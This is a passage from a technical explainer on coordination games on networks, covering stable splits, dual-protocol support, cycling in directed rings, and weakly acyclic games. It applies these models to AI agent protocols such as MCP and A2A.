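With two options and no private bonuses, a split is stable exactly when the X users form a q-cohesive group and the Y users form a (1 − q)-cohesive one. If the network has no such split, only shared conventions are stable.

A stable split between conventions is impossible when every agent has an equal link to every other. Suppose k agents use X and m use Y, and each match is worth a on X and b on Y. An X user stays only if a(k − 1) ≥ bm, and a Y user stays only if b(m − 1) ≥ ak. Adding the two inequalities gives −a − b ≥ 0, which is impossible when matches have positive value. The same argument applies to any two protocols in use, so it also rules out stable splits among three or more.

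Private bonuses can make splits stable again. If a match is worth 1 on either option, the same addition shows that a stable split requires an X user and a Y user whose preferences between the options differ by at least 2. The split between JSON and XML met this condition because the agents' bonuses made their preferences differ by 3.5.

A split also cannot be stable if all the agents connect only to a single hub, because each of them does best by matching the hub. On other connected networks, splits are unstable if X is so much better than Y that one neighbour on X is enough to make any agent switch to it. If no agent has more than four neighbours, this requires the payoff from a match on X to be more than three times the payoff from a match on Y. Every split has at least one link between an X user and a Y user, and the Y user would then switch. All-Y is still stable, because nobody has a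 neighbour on X.

Splits are most likely between equally good protocols. Morris proves that a stable split between two equally good options always exists if the population is infinite and the number of agents within n links of a given agent grows more slowly than exponentially. The line and both grids meet these conditions. Since conventions are by definition about equally good, network structure alone will often be enough to sustain two of them.

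### Supporting both protocols

An agent at the boundary between X and Y may prefer to support both. It can then match every neighbour, but it must pay for the extra development and maintenance. In Easley and Kleinberg's version, two agents that each support both use whichever gives the higher payoff, and each such agent incurs a single cost c however many neighbours it has.

This option preserves the exact potential. Let v(sᵢ, sⱼ) be what each of two neighbours gains from their link, before any costs. It is a if both support X and that is their best common protocol, b if their best common protocol is Y, and 0 if they have none. The potential is

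P(s) = the sum of v(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all links − the sum of the costs that dual agents pay.

The earlier proof for networks still applies, because both agents on a link gain the same amount and the cost of supporting more than one protocol acts like a negative private bonus. This cost may differ from agent to agent.

A cohesive group can also switch protocols if supporting both reduces an agent's payoff by a small enough amount, c. In the example of the four agents on Y, c must be less than 3. One member can then add X while keeping its three matches on Y, which raises its payoff from 6 to 9 − c. The other members can now reach this agent through X too, so they have more reason to add X than it had. Once all four support X, nobody needs Y, so they drop it to avoid losing c, and each ends with a payoff of 12. If c is greater than 3, no member adds X first.

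### Which protocol spreads

Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, studied what happens when two communities with different conventions begin to interact. In their example, 100 researchers stand in a line, and each is equally likely to meet any of four neighbours, the nearest two on each side. Researchers 1 to 10 subscribe to electronic network α, and the rest subscribe to network β. Two α users get 10 each when they meet, and two β users get 8 each. When an α user meets a β user, the α user gets 4 and the β user gets 7.

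Everyone would be better off on α, but its threshold is 4/(3 + 4) = 4/7, so β is risk-dominant. In each period, all the researchers choose a best response to the previous period's choices. The outcome depends on c, the extra cost of subscribing to both:

- If c is above 2, nobody subscribes to both. Researcher 10, who has two neighbours on each network, expects 7 from α and 7.5 from β, and switches to β. The boundary keeps moving, and β eliminates α.
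- If c is 1, researcher 10 expects 8 from subscribing to both. Researchers 10 and 11 do so, nobody else changes, and α and β coexist.
- If c is below 0.5, dual subscriptions spread further into the β community. The researchers behind this wave find that all their neighbours can use α, so they drop β, and α eventually takes over.

Goyal and Janssen prove a general version for agents spread continuously round a circle, provided that both communities start large enough. The better convention wins below a critical cost and the risk-dominant one wins above it. With the payoffs in the example, their formula gives a critical cost of 4/3. The two conventions coexist only at exactly this cost, which Goyal and Janssen attribute to the continuum of agents. With separate individuals, as in the line of researchers, the conventions can coexist over a range of costs.

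If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, coexistence is unstable. Starting from 10 α users and 90 β users, if c is below 0.3, all the researchers subscribe to both and then move to α; otherwise, they all move to β. Starting from 90 α users and 10 β users, they all end up with α whatever the value of c. In the line, reversing the sizes of the two communities would not change the result.

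The unequal payoffs of 4 and 7 also rule out the potential argument. Suppose agent 1 uses α and agent 2 uses β. Agent 1 adds β (a gain of 4 − c), agent 2 switches to α (a gain of 2), agent 1 drops β (a gain of c), and agent 2 returns to β (a loss of 3). The agents are back where they started, with a total net gain of 3. In a game with an exact potential, the total would be 0, so this game has none. The agents may not cycle, because no best-responding agent would make the last move at a loss, but proving convergence requires a different argument.

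In Goyal and Janssen's model, a convention that is both better and risk-dominant wins no matter how much payoff agents lose by supporting both conventions. But Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2007), in *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks*, found that an inferior incumbent can survive on some networks, though only if the payoff agents lose by using both technologies is in a narrow middle range.

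An example from Immorlica's lecture notes, *Algorithmic and Economic Aspects of Networks*, shows why. Groups of three agents form an infinite line, and each agent is linked to all six agents in the two adjacent groups. With payoffs rescaled to whole numbers, a match on the new protocol X has a payoff of 7, and a match on the incumbent Y has a payoff of 5. If agents could not support both protocols, X would spread through the whole line.

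Suppose group 0 adopts X. Each agent in group 1 then has three neighbours on X and three on Y. It would get 21 from X, 15 from Y, and 36 minus the cost from supporting both. If group 1 supports both, each agent in group 2 can still reach all six neighbours through Y, for a payoff of 30, and would get 36 minus the cost from supporting both.

| Cost of supporting both | Group 1 | Group 2 | Result |
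|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Supports both, then drops Y | Supports both, then drops Y | X spreads |
| Between 6 and 15 | Supports both | Keeps Y | X stops |
| Above 15 | Switches to X | Switches to X | X spreads |

In the middle range, group 1 stays compatible with Y, so group 2 has no reason to change. If supporting both protocols reduced its payoff more, group 1 would drop Y, and group 2 would have to choose whether to keep it.

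Yu and Choi (2019), in *A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs*, restate the general condition for this kind of line. Payoffs are scaled so that two neighbours each get 1 − q for matching on X and q for matching on Y, and an agent that supports both protocols loses r per neighbour. For q up to 1/2, X can spread if r ≥ q/2 or q + r ≤ 1/2, and is blocked otherwise. They also prove that, among networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, a branching network with no loops is the hardest for a new protocol to take over.

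The range of costs that protects an incumbent therefore depends on the network. Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, point out that the conditions in both earlier papers apply only to particular classes of networks, and determine which options can spread when the network can have any shape. In one example, matching on the better option gives each agent 11 and matching on the other gives each 10, while in a mismatch the user of the better option gets 0 and the other agent gets 3. If dual support costs less than 5/3 per interaction, only the better option can spread from a finite group to everyone. Above 40/19, only the other option can. Between these values, either can, depending on the network.

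Firms may also have reasons to make their products partly compatible. Immorlica and colleagues extend their model to several technologies and find that two incumbents can use limited compatibility as a "strategic alliance" against a third.

### Agent protocols in practice

Developers of AI agents face similar choices, but nobody has measured the payoffs, links and costs, which testing these models would require. Applying the models to the history of agent protocols is therefore only an interpretation.

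The two best-known protocols do different jobs. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different vendors find one another and delegate tasks. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the "vertical" layer between an agent and its tools, and A2A as the "horizontal" layer between agents. Because neither protocol replaces the other, their coexistence is not a failure to coordinate, and an agent that uses both is not a dual agent in the models' sense.

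The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs, now hosts both A2A and MCP. A2A had been a Linux Foundation project since June 2025, according to *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation launched in December 2025 and accepted A2A in August 2026. By October, it had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The protocols have not merged, but the foundation also hosts agentgateway, a proxy that Trent describes as a mediation layer for routing, policy and monitoring. Shared infrastructure of this kind could make it easier to support several protocols.

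It is harder to tell how widely developers use A2A. Its own announcement reports more than 150 backers and built-in support from Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft Azure, but *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Backing a standard takes much less work than rebuilding software around it, and developers can use A2A to connect only with others who have adopted it. In October 2026, Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, was still asking how companies should think about MCP, A2A and a further protocol, ARD.

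The models fit competing versions of one protocol better than they fit MCP and A2A. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the message format, so software written for one version can misread messages from the other. For example, a task status that was "working" is now "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, discusses the problems of "mixed fleets" that contain both versions. MCP's July 2026 version also broke with the earlier standard, particularly for services that run on many servers.

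A developer can deal with such a change by supporting both versions for a while. If this takes little effort, then judging by the models, the old version should disappear once most of a developer's partners can use the new one. If it takes moderate effort, the developers who support both could become a buffer like group 1, since partners who can still reach them through the old version have little reason to upgrade. A maintainer can end this by withdrawing the old version. The MCP update included a deprecation policy, which is explained in *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a guide to the release candidate.

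Developers and their companies usually choose which protocols an agent supports, and the agent can use only those. Similarly, players in Goyal and Janssen's model invest in one or both conventions before they meet, then use one they share. A2A agents publish an "agent card" that lists their capabilities and how to contact them. Another agent can read the card and negotiate the form of the exchange, within the limits the developers have set.

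If developers choose the protocol, the players in the game are companies, and one decision can move many agents at once. Suppose a single company owned all four agents in the cohesive group on Y. Moving them together would raise their total payoff from 24 to 48, so the company would switch immediately, even without dual support. Cohesion among agents owned by different companies would still be an obstacle unless the companies agreed to move together. A standards foundation gives them a place to negotiate such agreements. Unlike best-responding agents, companies can also plan ahead and respond to announcements.

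When a large cloud provider builds in a protocol, it makes the protocol easier for all its customers to adopt and may act as a hub that they want to match. A small developer probably gains far more from being compatible with the provider than the provider gains in return. That imbalance would not fit Morris's model, which assumes that links run in both directions and count equally. He describes this symmetry as a substantive assumption that many of his results need.

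## One-way influence: games with no stable outcome

When the two agents on a link gain equally from a match, the network has an exact potential, so improvements must end. But many links are one-sided. For example, an agent that reads another's reports gains if both use the same format, while the agent that writes them may gain nothing. With one-way influence, a game with as few as three agents can have the join-the-crowd property and still have no stable outcome.

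### Coordination on a directed network

Apt and colleagues model this kind of influence with arrows. An arrow from agent j to agent i means that i gains from matching j, and its weight w(j→i) is the size of the gain. The arrow from i to j can have a different weight, or there may be no such arrow. Each agent i has its own set of options and gets a bonus βᵢ(x), which is zero or a positive whole number, for using option x. Its payoff is

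uᵢ(s) = βᵢ(sᵢ) + the sum of w(j→i) over every agent j that has an arrow to i and uses the same option as i.

All weights are positive, so an agent never loses when another joins its option. What happens on other options doesn't affect the agent, so the game has no spillovers.

The potential function for two-way links no longer works, because when j moves away from i, i's payoff falls but j's may not change.

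### Three agents that never settle

In the smallest counterexample from Apt and colleagues, three agents form a ring:

| Agent | Options | Gets a bonus of 1 for | Gains 2 by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a or b | a | agent 3 |
| **2** | a or c | c | agent 1 |
| **3** | b or c | b | agent 2 |

Each agent has only one option in common with the agent it wants to match, and it gets no bonus for that option. Agent 1, for example, can match agent 3 only on b. It gets 2 from b if agent 3 is using b and 0 otherwise, and it always gets 1 from a, so its best response is b if agent 3 uses b and a otherwise. Similarly, agent 2 uses a if agent 1 does and c otherwise, and agent 3 uses c if agent 2 does and b otherwise.

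Suppose they start at (a, a, b):

| Profile | Payoffs | Best-response move | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a, b) | 1, 2, 1 | Agent 1 joins agent 3 on b | 1 → 2 |
| (b, a, b) | 2, 0, 1 | Agent 2, now unmatched, takes its bonus on c | 0 → 1 |
| (b, c, b) | 2, 1, 1 | Agent 3 joins agent 2 on c | 1 → 2 |
| (b, c, c) | 0, 1, 2 | Agent 1, now unmatched, takes its bonus on a | 0 → 1 |
| (a, c, c) | 1, 1, 2 | Agent 2 joins agent 1 on a | 1 → 2 |
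| (a, a, c) | 1, 2, 0 | Agent 3, now unmatched, takes its bonus on b | 0 → 1 |

The last move returns them to (a, a, b). At each of these six profiles exactly one agent wants to switch, so changing the order of turns cannot break the cycle.

The game has only two other profiles. At (a, c, b), every agent has its bonus but would rather have a match. At (b, a, c), no agent has a bonus or a match, and each would rather have its bonus. In both profiles all three agents want to switch, and whichever moves first brings the group into the cycle, so none of the eight profiles is stable.

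Each agent wants to match the agent behind it in the ring, but because its options are limited, it takes its bonus exactly when that agent does not, as if it wanted to differ. A stable outcome would therefore require agents to alternate around the ring between taking the bonus and matching, which is impossible with an odd number of agents. Engineers use the same principle to build electronic oscillators, by connecting an odd number of inverters in a loop.

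A counterexample needs at least three agents. If only one of two agents influences the other, it can choose its favourite option and the other can best-respond, which is stable. If they influence each other, even unequally, rescaling their payoffs makes the influence symmetric, so the game has a potential and therefore a stable outcome.

### Opening every option to everyone

The three agents have no option in common, so they could not have reached a shared convention. But unequal option sets alone do not cause the instability. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) studies games in which agents can also have different options, but the links run both ways and a stable outcome always exists.

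Nor are unequal option sets necessary. Let all three agents use all three options, and add 2 to each agent's bonuses for its original pair. The bonuses are now:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 | 3 | 2 |

An agent can always get at least 3 by choosing its favourite option. The newly opened option gives at most 2, even with a match, so it is never a best response. Both original options give 2 more than before, so the choice between them is unchanged. The agents therefore have the same best responses as before, and the game still has no stable outcome. Apt and colleagues use this version inside a larger example.

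A shared convention is now possible, but the agent who likes it least always leaves. If all three use a, agent 3 gets 2 and can get 3 by switching to b. Agent 2 has the same incentive to leave all-b, and agent 1 to leave all-c. The group would do better by keeping any shared convention, which gives a total payoff of 11, than in the cycle, where the total is 9 or 10.

The bonuses give the agents the same preferences as the voters in Condorcet's paradox. Two of the three agents prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

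### A version without weights or bonuses

Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs*, first gave the counterexample in a form with nine agents, where every arrow has weight 1 and no agent gets a bonus. Six of the agents have the same effect as the weights and bonuses in the smaller game.

Three agents are relays. Each relay has an incoming arrow from one ring agent and an outgoing arrow to the next ring agent, so its best response is always to copy the first of the two. A ring agent that matches the ring agent behind it therefore gains 1 directly and 1 through the relay, as if the direct arrow between them had weight 2.

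The other three agents have only one option each. The agent fixed on a has an arrow to agent 1, the one fixed on c to agent 2, and the one fixed on b to agent 3. A ring agent can always get 1 by matching its fixed neighbour, and this payoff replaces the bonus. These fixed neighbours could represent old systems that nobody can update.

In a stable outcome, every relay would have to agree with the agent it copies, since a relay that disagreed would gain 1 by switching. That leaves the same eight combinations for the ring agents, and none of them is stable. If the relays start in agreement with the agents they copy, the cycle takes twelve steps instead of six. After a ring agent switches, the next one is indifferent until the relay between them has switched too.

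### Where stable outcomes return

Apt and colleagues also showed that a one-way ring of any length has a stable outcome if at most two agents have bonuses, whatever the weights. The same holds if at most two arrows have a weight other than 1, whatever the bonuses. The three-agent ring has three of each, so it narrowly fails both conditions.

The simplest case is a ring in which every arrow has weight 1. An agent's favourites are the options with its highest bonus. If the agent behind it uses a favourite, copying that agent is the best response. If not, any favourite is at least as good as copying, because every other option has a bonus at least 1 lower. So each agent can always best-respond with a favourite.

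When the agents revise in order round the ring, play eventually stops. Once every agent is using one of its favourites, an agent switches only to copy the agent behind it, and only if that option is also one of its own favourites. A single option then spreads forward until it reaches an agent that already uses it or doesn't count it as a favourite. No agent beyond that point has a reason to change.

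This argument works only because bonuses are whole numbers. Halving every payoff in the three-agent ring makes matches worth 1 and bonuses 0.5. All the weights are then 1, but the agents make the same choices as before and never settle. Stability depends on how many agents would give up a favourite for a match. The rings that Apt and colleagues prove stable have at most two such agents, while the counterexample has three.

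A network without loops always has a stable outcome, for any weights, bonuses and option sets. The agents can be numbered so that arrows run only from lower numbers to higher ones. The first agent chooses its favourite option, and each later agent best-responds to the choices already made. The result is stable because no agent is influenced by those who choose after it.

The agents also settle if they revise in any other order. When an agent improves, its own payoff rises and those of lower-numbered agents stay the same. The list of payoffs, ordered by agent number, therefore moves up in dictionary order, whatever happens to the later entries. This cannot continue forever because the number of profiles is finite. Once the agents settle, no joint move can benefit every member of a group, because the lowest-numbered member gains nothing from the others' moves.

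Such a hierarchy does not always produce a shared convention, because two agents at the top may use different options. But if only one agent has no incoming arrows, all options are open to everyone, and nobody has a bonus, then every agent ends up using the top agent's option.

With two options, the two-stage order of moves still leads to a stable outcome, because the proof of this uses only the join-the-crowd property. But a two-option ring can cycle if agents move in a different order.

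Stable outcomes also exist in some networks with several loops. For example, an open chain of rings, each sharing one agent with the next, has a stable outcome if all weights are 1 and there are no bonuses. A standard for protecting Ethernet networks uses this layout. Apt and colleagues conjecture that a game without weights or bonuses can lack a stable outcome only if some agent has at least three incoming arrows, as in the nine-agent game. They report that extensive computer simulations support it.

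### Testing for a stable outcome

Deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete for networks in general. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed outcome is stable, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also give a fast method for every other problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Apt and colleagues prove this by turning 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a coordination game.

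A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause.

In the corresponding game, each variable is an agent that chooses "true" or "false". It has no incoming arrows, so either choice is a best response. Each clause is a ring of three agents like the one above, with slightly different payoffs. Each agent in the ring represents one of the clause's demands. It can also choose the value demanded, and it has an incoming arrow of weight 4 from the agent for the variable in that demand.

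If the variable has the required value, the ring agent can gain 4 by matching it, which is more than it can gain from the ring. It then stays there, which breaks the loop and lets the other two agents settle. If the variables meet none of the three requirements, the ring has no stable outcome. The whole game therefore has a stable outcome exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Relays can replace the weights, and fixed agents can replace the bonuses, so the result holds even in the simplest version of the model.

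This is a worst-case result. Someone designing a network of agents can still check a small network by listing its profiles, and can rule out the problem in a large one by avoiding loops.

### When agents can abstain

*Social Network Games* (Simon and Apt, 2012) studies agents that can each adopt one of several products or abstain for a payoff of 0. An adopter's payoff is the total weight of the arrows reaching it from agents that use the same product, minus a *threshold*, which represents the agent's resistance to adopting that product. An agent with no incoming arrows gets a fixed positive payoff for adopting any of its products.

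The cycle can persist even when agents are allowed to abstain. Simon and Apt's example has the same ring of three agents, each with an arrow from a fixed agent. Suppose the arrows round the ring have weight 0.6, those from the fixed agents have weight 0.3, and every threshold is 0.1. A ring agent gets 0.5 from matching the agent behind it and can always get 0.2 from its fixed neighbour, so abstaining is never a best response and the agents cycle as before. Simon and Apt also show that a stable outcome exists if all agents have the same two products.

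This example depends on the fixed agents. If every agent has at least one incoming arrow, universal abstention is stable, because a lone adopter would bear its threshold and match nobody. On a one-way ring, the only other stable outcomes are shared conventions. Adopting a product without a match gives a negative payoff, so each adopter must use the same product as the agent behind it, all the way round the ring.

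In larger networks where everyone has an incoming arrow, adoption of a product can last only if the product has a self-sustaining core, a group of agents all connected to one another by paths of arrows within the group. Each member must get enough weight from the others to meet its threshold for that product. Such a core resembles the cohesive groups that let a convention survive on two-way networks. If no product has one, the only stable outcome is that every agent abstains.

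Deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete here too. Simon and Apt's proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. The numbers become weights, and an uneven division sets a ring of agents cycling. That problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits, so we could conclude little about ordinary networks from this proof alone. The later proof from 3-SAT is more informative because it works when all weights are 1.

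### Is influence between agents really one-sided?

One-sided influence is common, although these examples are contrived in some respects. Apt and colleagues give the example of countries choosing between trade treaties, where the weight of an arrow is the share of one country's imports that comes from another. A small country may get most of its imports from a large neighbour that buys very little from it.

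In *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021) distinguish three kinds of non-reciprocal relationship. Influence may run only one way, as when a city pollutes a river that then flows past another city. It may be mutual but unequal, as between a monopolist and its customers. Or one side may gain while the other loses, as in extortion.

In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to produce and can benefit from what others produce. A one-way ring of three players can cycle in this game too, with production passing backwards from player to player. The game has an equilibrium in which each player produces half its target amount, but players who start at zero or the full amount never reach it. Agents choosing between message formats have no halfway option.

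A one-way loop could arise in a team of AI agents where a planner sends instructions to a programmer, the programmer sends code to a tester, and the tester reports to the planner. If each agent's payoff depends only on whether it can read what it receives, each is influenced only by the agent before it. A single developer could avoid the problem by rewarding each agent for the team's total payoff, which would then be a potential. In the original three-agent ring, the agents would stop at (a, a, b), where the total is 4 and any single switch would reduce it to 3. Agents from different companies may not share a reward in this way.

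The cycle can survive even when influence isn't completely one-way. Suppose each agent in the original ring also gains v by matching the agent ahead of it. At (a, a, b), agent 1 now gets 1 + v from a and 2 from b, so it still switches if v is less than 1. The same condition applies to the other two switches that gave up a bonus for a match, and the three switches by unmatched agents still raise their payoffs. No profile is stable until v reaches 1. With smaller bonuses, even a slight imbalance between the two matches prevents a stable outcome. For example, there is none when the bonuses are 0.05, a match with the agent behind is worth 2, and a match with the agent ahead is worth 1.9.

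The imbalance has to run consistently round a loop. Bayer and colleagues show that rescaling can make mutual but unequal influence symmetric if the strengths of influence round every loop have the same product in both directions, which is also the test for additive dyadic games. Influence fails this test when each agent in a loop cares more about the agent behind it than the one ahead.

Experiments with language models show unequal influence, but mostly of a kind that doesn't prevent a stable outcome. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed 12 agents running a larger model with 12 running a smaller one from the same family. Each model started with its own meaningless label, and agents repeatedly heard labels from one another. The larger model's label won in 67% to 83% of trials across four families, where equal influence would give 50%. To explain similar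 results with three models, they assign each model a single overall strength. This ranks the agents, which rules out the kind of loop that prevents stability.

Other studies leave more room for loops. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), language-model agents build their own networks, and the receiving agent sets the weight of each connection, so the weights between two agents can differ by direction. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how open several older models were to their peers' opinions, with averages from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents in these experiments received no payoff for matching labels or opinions, so the results are only indirect evidence about the arrows in a coordination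 game.

The more unusual requirement is that agents differ sharply in what they can use or want to use. Suppose all options are open to everyone and all agents use x. An agent switches only if its bonus for some other option exceeds its bonus for x by more than the total weight of its incoming arrows. If no agent has such a strong preference, all-x is stable, however one-sided the influence. Alternative conventions are about equally good by definition, so flexible agents will usually not have a preference this strong, though agents tied to different legacy formats may.

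## Weakly acyclic games: when some sequence of improvements succeeds

On a network with one-way links, agents can fail to settle even when every agent can choose any option and a shared convention is stable. In some of these games, whether they settle depends only on the order in which they move.

Suppose three agents form a ring, and each gains 1 by using the same format as the agent behind it. Agent 1 wants to match agent 3, agent 2 wants to match agent 1, and agent 3 wants to match agent 2. The formats are JSON and XML, and nobody has a bonus. All-JSON and all-XML are both stable. In any other profile one agent is alone on its format, and two agents want to switch:

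- The lone agent wants to join the other two, which would end the disagreement.
- The agent just after it in the ring wants to copy it, which would leave the remaining agent alone instead.

Suppose agent 1 starts on JSON and agents 2 and 3 start on XML. If agents 2, 1 and 3 move in that order, each copying the agent behind it, agent 1 ends up alone on XML. Three more moves in the same order return everyone to the starting profile, much as in the earlier cycle, where three agents valued their matches unequally. Every agent gets the same number of turns and every move raises the mover's payoff from 0 to 1, but the agents never agree if they keep moving in this order. Apt and colleagues show that this can happen on any one-way ring of three or more agents.

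Many other schedules end the disagreement. One is to rank the agents and always let the highest-ranked agent that wants to switch do so next. Any ranking works, because the cycle could continue only if agent 2 outranked agent 1, agent 1 outranked agent 3, and agent 3 outranked agent 2.

Drawing agents at random, with each of the three equally likely at every step, also leads to agreement. The lone agent is drawn with probability 1/3, and agreement follows. Otherwise, either a different agent becomes the lone one or nothing changes, and the next draw has the same chance of success. Agreement therefore takes three draws on average, and the chance that the agents are still split after 20 draws is about 0.03%.

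Larger rings take much longer to settle. Suppose k neighbouring agents in a ring of n use JSON and the rest use XML. Only the first agent in each block wants to switch, so each draw lengthens the JSON block by one with probability 1/n and shortens it by one with the same probability. The length follows a random walk, which reaches 0 or n after nk(n − k)/2 draws on average. For 100 agents split evenly, that is 125,000 draws. Apt and colleagues proved that if the agents instead take turns in order round the ring, they stop within 2n − 1 moves, which is 199 for 100 agents.

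### Four properties in order of strength

A game is weakly acyclic if at least one improvement path from every profile ends in a stable outcome. It is *weakly acyclic under best response* if there is always such a path on which every mover switches to a best response. Milchtaich places these properties in a chain, in which each implies the next:

1. Every improvement path ends (the finite improvement property).
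2. Every path of best-response moves ends.
3. The game is weakly acyclic under best response.
4. The game is weakly acyclic.

None of the implications can be reversed. Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*, give a two-agent game where best responses always end but smaller improvements can cycle, so it has property 2 without property 1. The two-format ring has property 3 without property 2. A game that Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, discuss has only property 4:

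| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both agents start on option 0 or 1 and always choose best responses, they cycle forever within the top-left corner of the payoff table. They can leave this cycle from (0, 1), where agent 1 gets nothing. Agent 1's best response there is option 1, which pays 2, but option 2 is also an improvement and pays 1. If agent 1 chooses option 2, agent 2 then switches to option 2 as well, and both get 3, which is the best outcome for both.

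### Weak potentials and priority rules

An ordinary potential rises with every improvement, so it cannot exist in a game whose improvements can cycle. A *weak potential* only has to rise with at least one of the available improvements at each unstable profile. Milchtaich's paper shows that a game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a weak potential.

If a weak potential exists, then at every profile that isn't stable, some improvement raises it. Agents who make only these improvements never return to an earlier profile, and since the number of profiles is finite, they must reach a stable outcome.

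For the converse, suppose the game is weakly acyclic. Let d(s) be the number of moves on the shortest improvement path from profile s to a stable outcome, and define P(s) = −d(s). At an unstable profile, the first move on a shortest path reduces d by one, so it raises P by one. Therefore P is a weak potential.

On the three-agent ring, P is 0 at the two shared conventions and −1 at the six splits. The lone agent's move raises P to 0, while the move that leads to another split leaves it at −1.

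Equivalently, a game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has an acyclic *priority rule*. A priority rule permits only some of the improvements at each profile, but always at least one if the profile is unstable, and it is acyclic if no sequence of permitted moves returns to an earlier profile. For the ring, one such rule is that the lone agent always moves first.

A priority rule can restrict both who moves and which option the mover takes. Apt and Simon study *schedulers*, which select only who moves and let that agent choose among its improvements. A scheduler may use the whole history of play, but they prove that if some scheduler always leads the agents to a stable outcome, so does one that considers only the current profile.

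In some weakly acyclic games, no scheduler can guarantee that play reaches a stable outcome. Apt and Simon give a two-agent game with a cycle of four profiles, at each of which only one agent wants to move, so the scheduler has no choice to make. At one of these profiles, agent 2 has two best responses, one that continues the cycle and one that leads to a stable outcome. Whether play leaves the cycle therefore depends on how agent 2 breaks the tie.

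### Why a random order works

Agents don't need to know the right order of moves if chance will eventually produce it. Suppose a game is weakly acyclic under best response, and at each step a random draw selects one agent. The agent keeps its action if it is already a best response, and otherwise switches to one, picking at random if there are several.

The proof that the agents settle uses an argument from Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games*:

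1. From every profile, some best-response path leads to a stable outcome. Choose a shortest one for each profile, and let T be the length of the longest of these.
2. From any profile, the agents have a positive probability of following the chosen path over the next T steps. Let ρ be the smallest of these probabilities. It is positive because the number of profiles is finite.
3. Once the agents reach a stable outcome they stay there. The probability that they have not settled after T steps is therefore at most 1 − ρ, and after mT steps it is at most (1 − ρ)ᵐ.
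4. As m grows, this bound falls to zero, so the agents settle with probability one.

The proof needs every agent to have some minimum chance of being drawn at every step, though these chances can differ. It also needs every best response to have some minimum chance of being chosen. In Apt and Simon's four-profile cycle, if agent 2 always breaks its tie the same way, drawing agents at random cannot end the cycle. If agents choose at random among all their improvements instead of only the best ones, the proof needs only weak acyclicity, not its best-response version.

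Weak acyclicity is also necessary for agents to be able to settle from every starting profile. A game without it has at least one profile from which no improvement path leads to a stable outcome, so agents who start there cannot settle under any order of moves.

The proof gives almost no information about speed. If ten agents settle by following a particular path of 20 moves, the chance of drawing the right agent 20 times in a row is 1 in 10²⁰, so the proof's bound on the average waiting time is about 2 × 10²¹ draws. Yet a ring of ten agents, split into two blocks of five, settles after 125 draws on average, because many different sequences lead to agreement.

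Fabrikant and colleagues argue that convergence of this kind is the realistic goal for most distributed systems. In their example from internet routing, three networks each choose where to forward traffic for a common destination. Each network's first choice is a route through both of the others, its second is to send directly, and its last is a route through just one of them. The only stable outcome is for all three to send directly. A temporary link failure can start a cycle of best responses, and an unlucky order of updates could keep it going indefinitely. If every network always has some chance of being the next to update, the cycle ends with probability one.

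According to *Preference graphs* (2025), Young introduced weak acyclicity to study agents with finite memories who best-respond to recent play.

### Two options and strategic complementarity

The two-format ring belongs to a much larger class of games that are always weakly acyclic, namely all games with two options, X and Y, and strategic complementarity, which means that an agent's gain from switching to an option never falls when others switch to it. The proof uses the same two-stage order of moves as for networks. Agents switch only from X to Y until nobody on X wants to move, and then only from Y to X until nobody on Y wants to move, which takes at most 2n moves. The result is stable because agents only leave Y during the second stage, so by complementarity nobody's gain from switching to Y can rise, and no agent on X wants to switch to Y. With two options every improvement is a best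 response, so the game is weakly acyclic under best response.

Apt and colleagues prove this for games with the join-the-crowd property. Complementarity is a weaker condition when there are two options, so the argument above also covers agents whose payoffs fall when others join them, provided that this never gives them a reason to switch to the other option. The argument does not require a network, symmetric influence or payoffs that are sums over links.

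In the two-stage order, moves to Y take priority over moves to X. Once no agent wants to move to Y, none will want to later, so the agents never return to the first stage.

Whoever sets the schedule can determine the convention by choosing which option takes precedence. For example, suppose agent 1 in the ring starts on JSON and the other two agents start on XML. If moves to XML come first, agent 1 switches and all three use XML. If moves to JSON come first, agents 2 and 3 switch in turn and all three use JSON.

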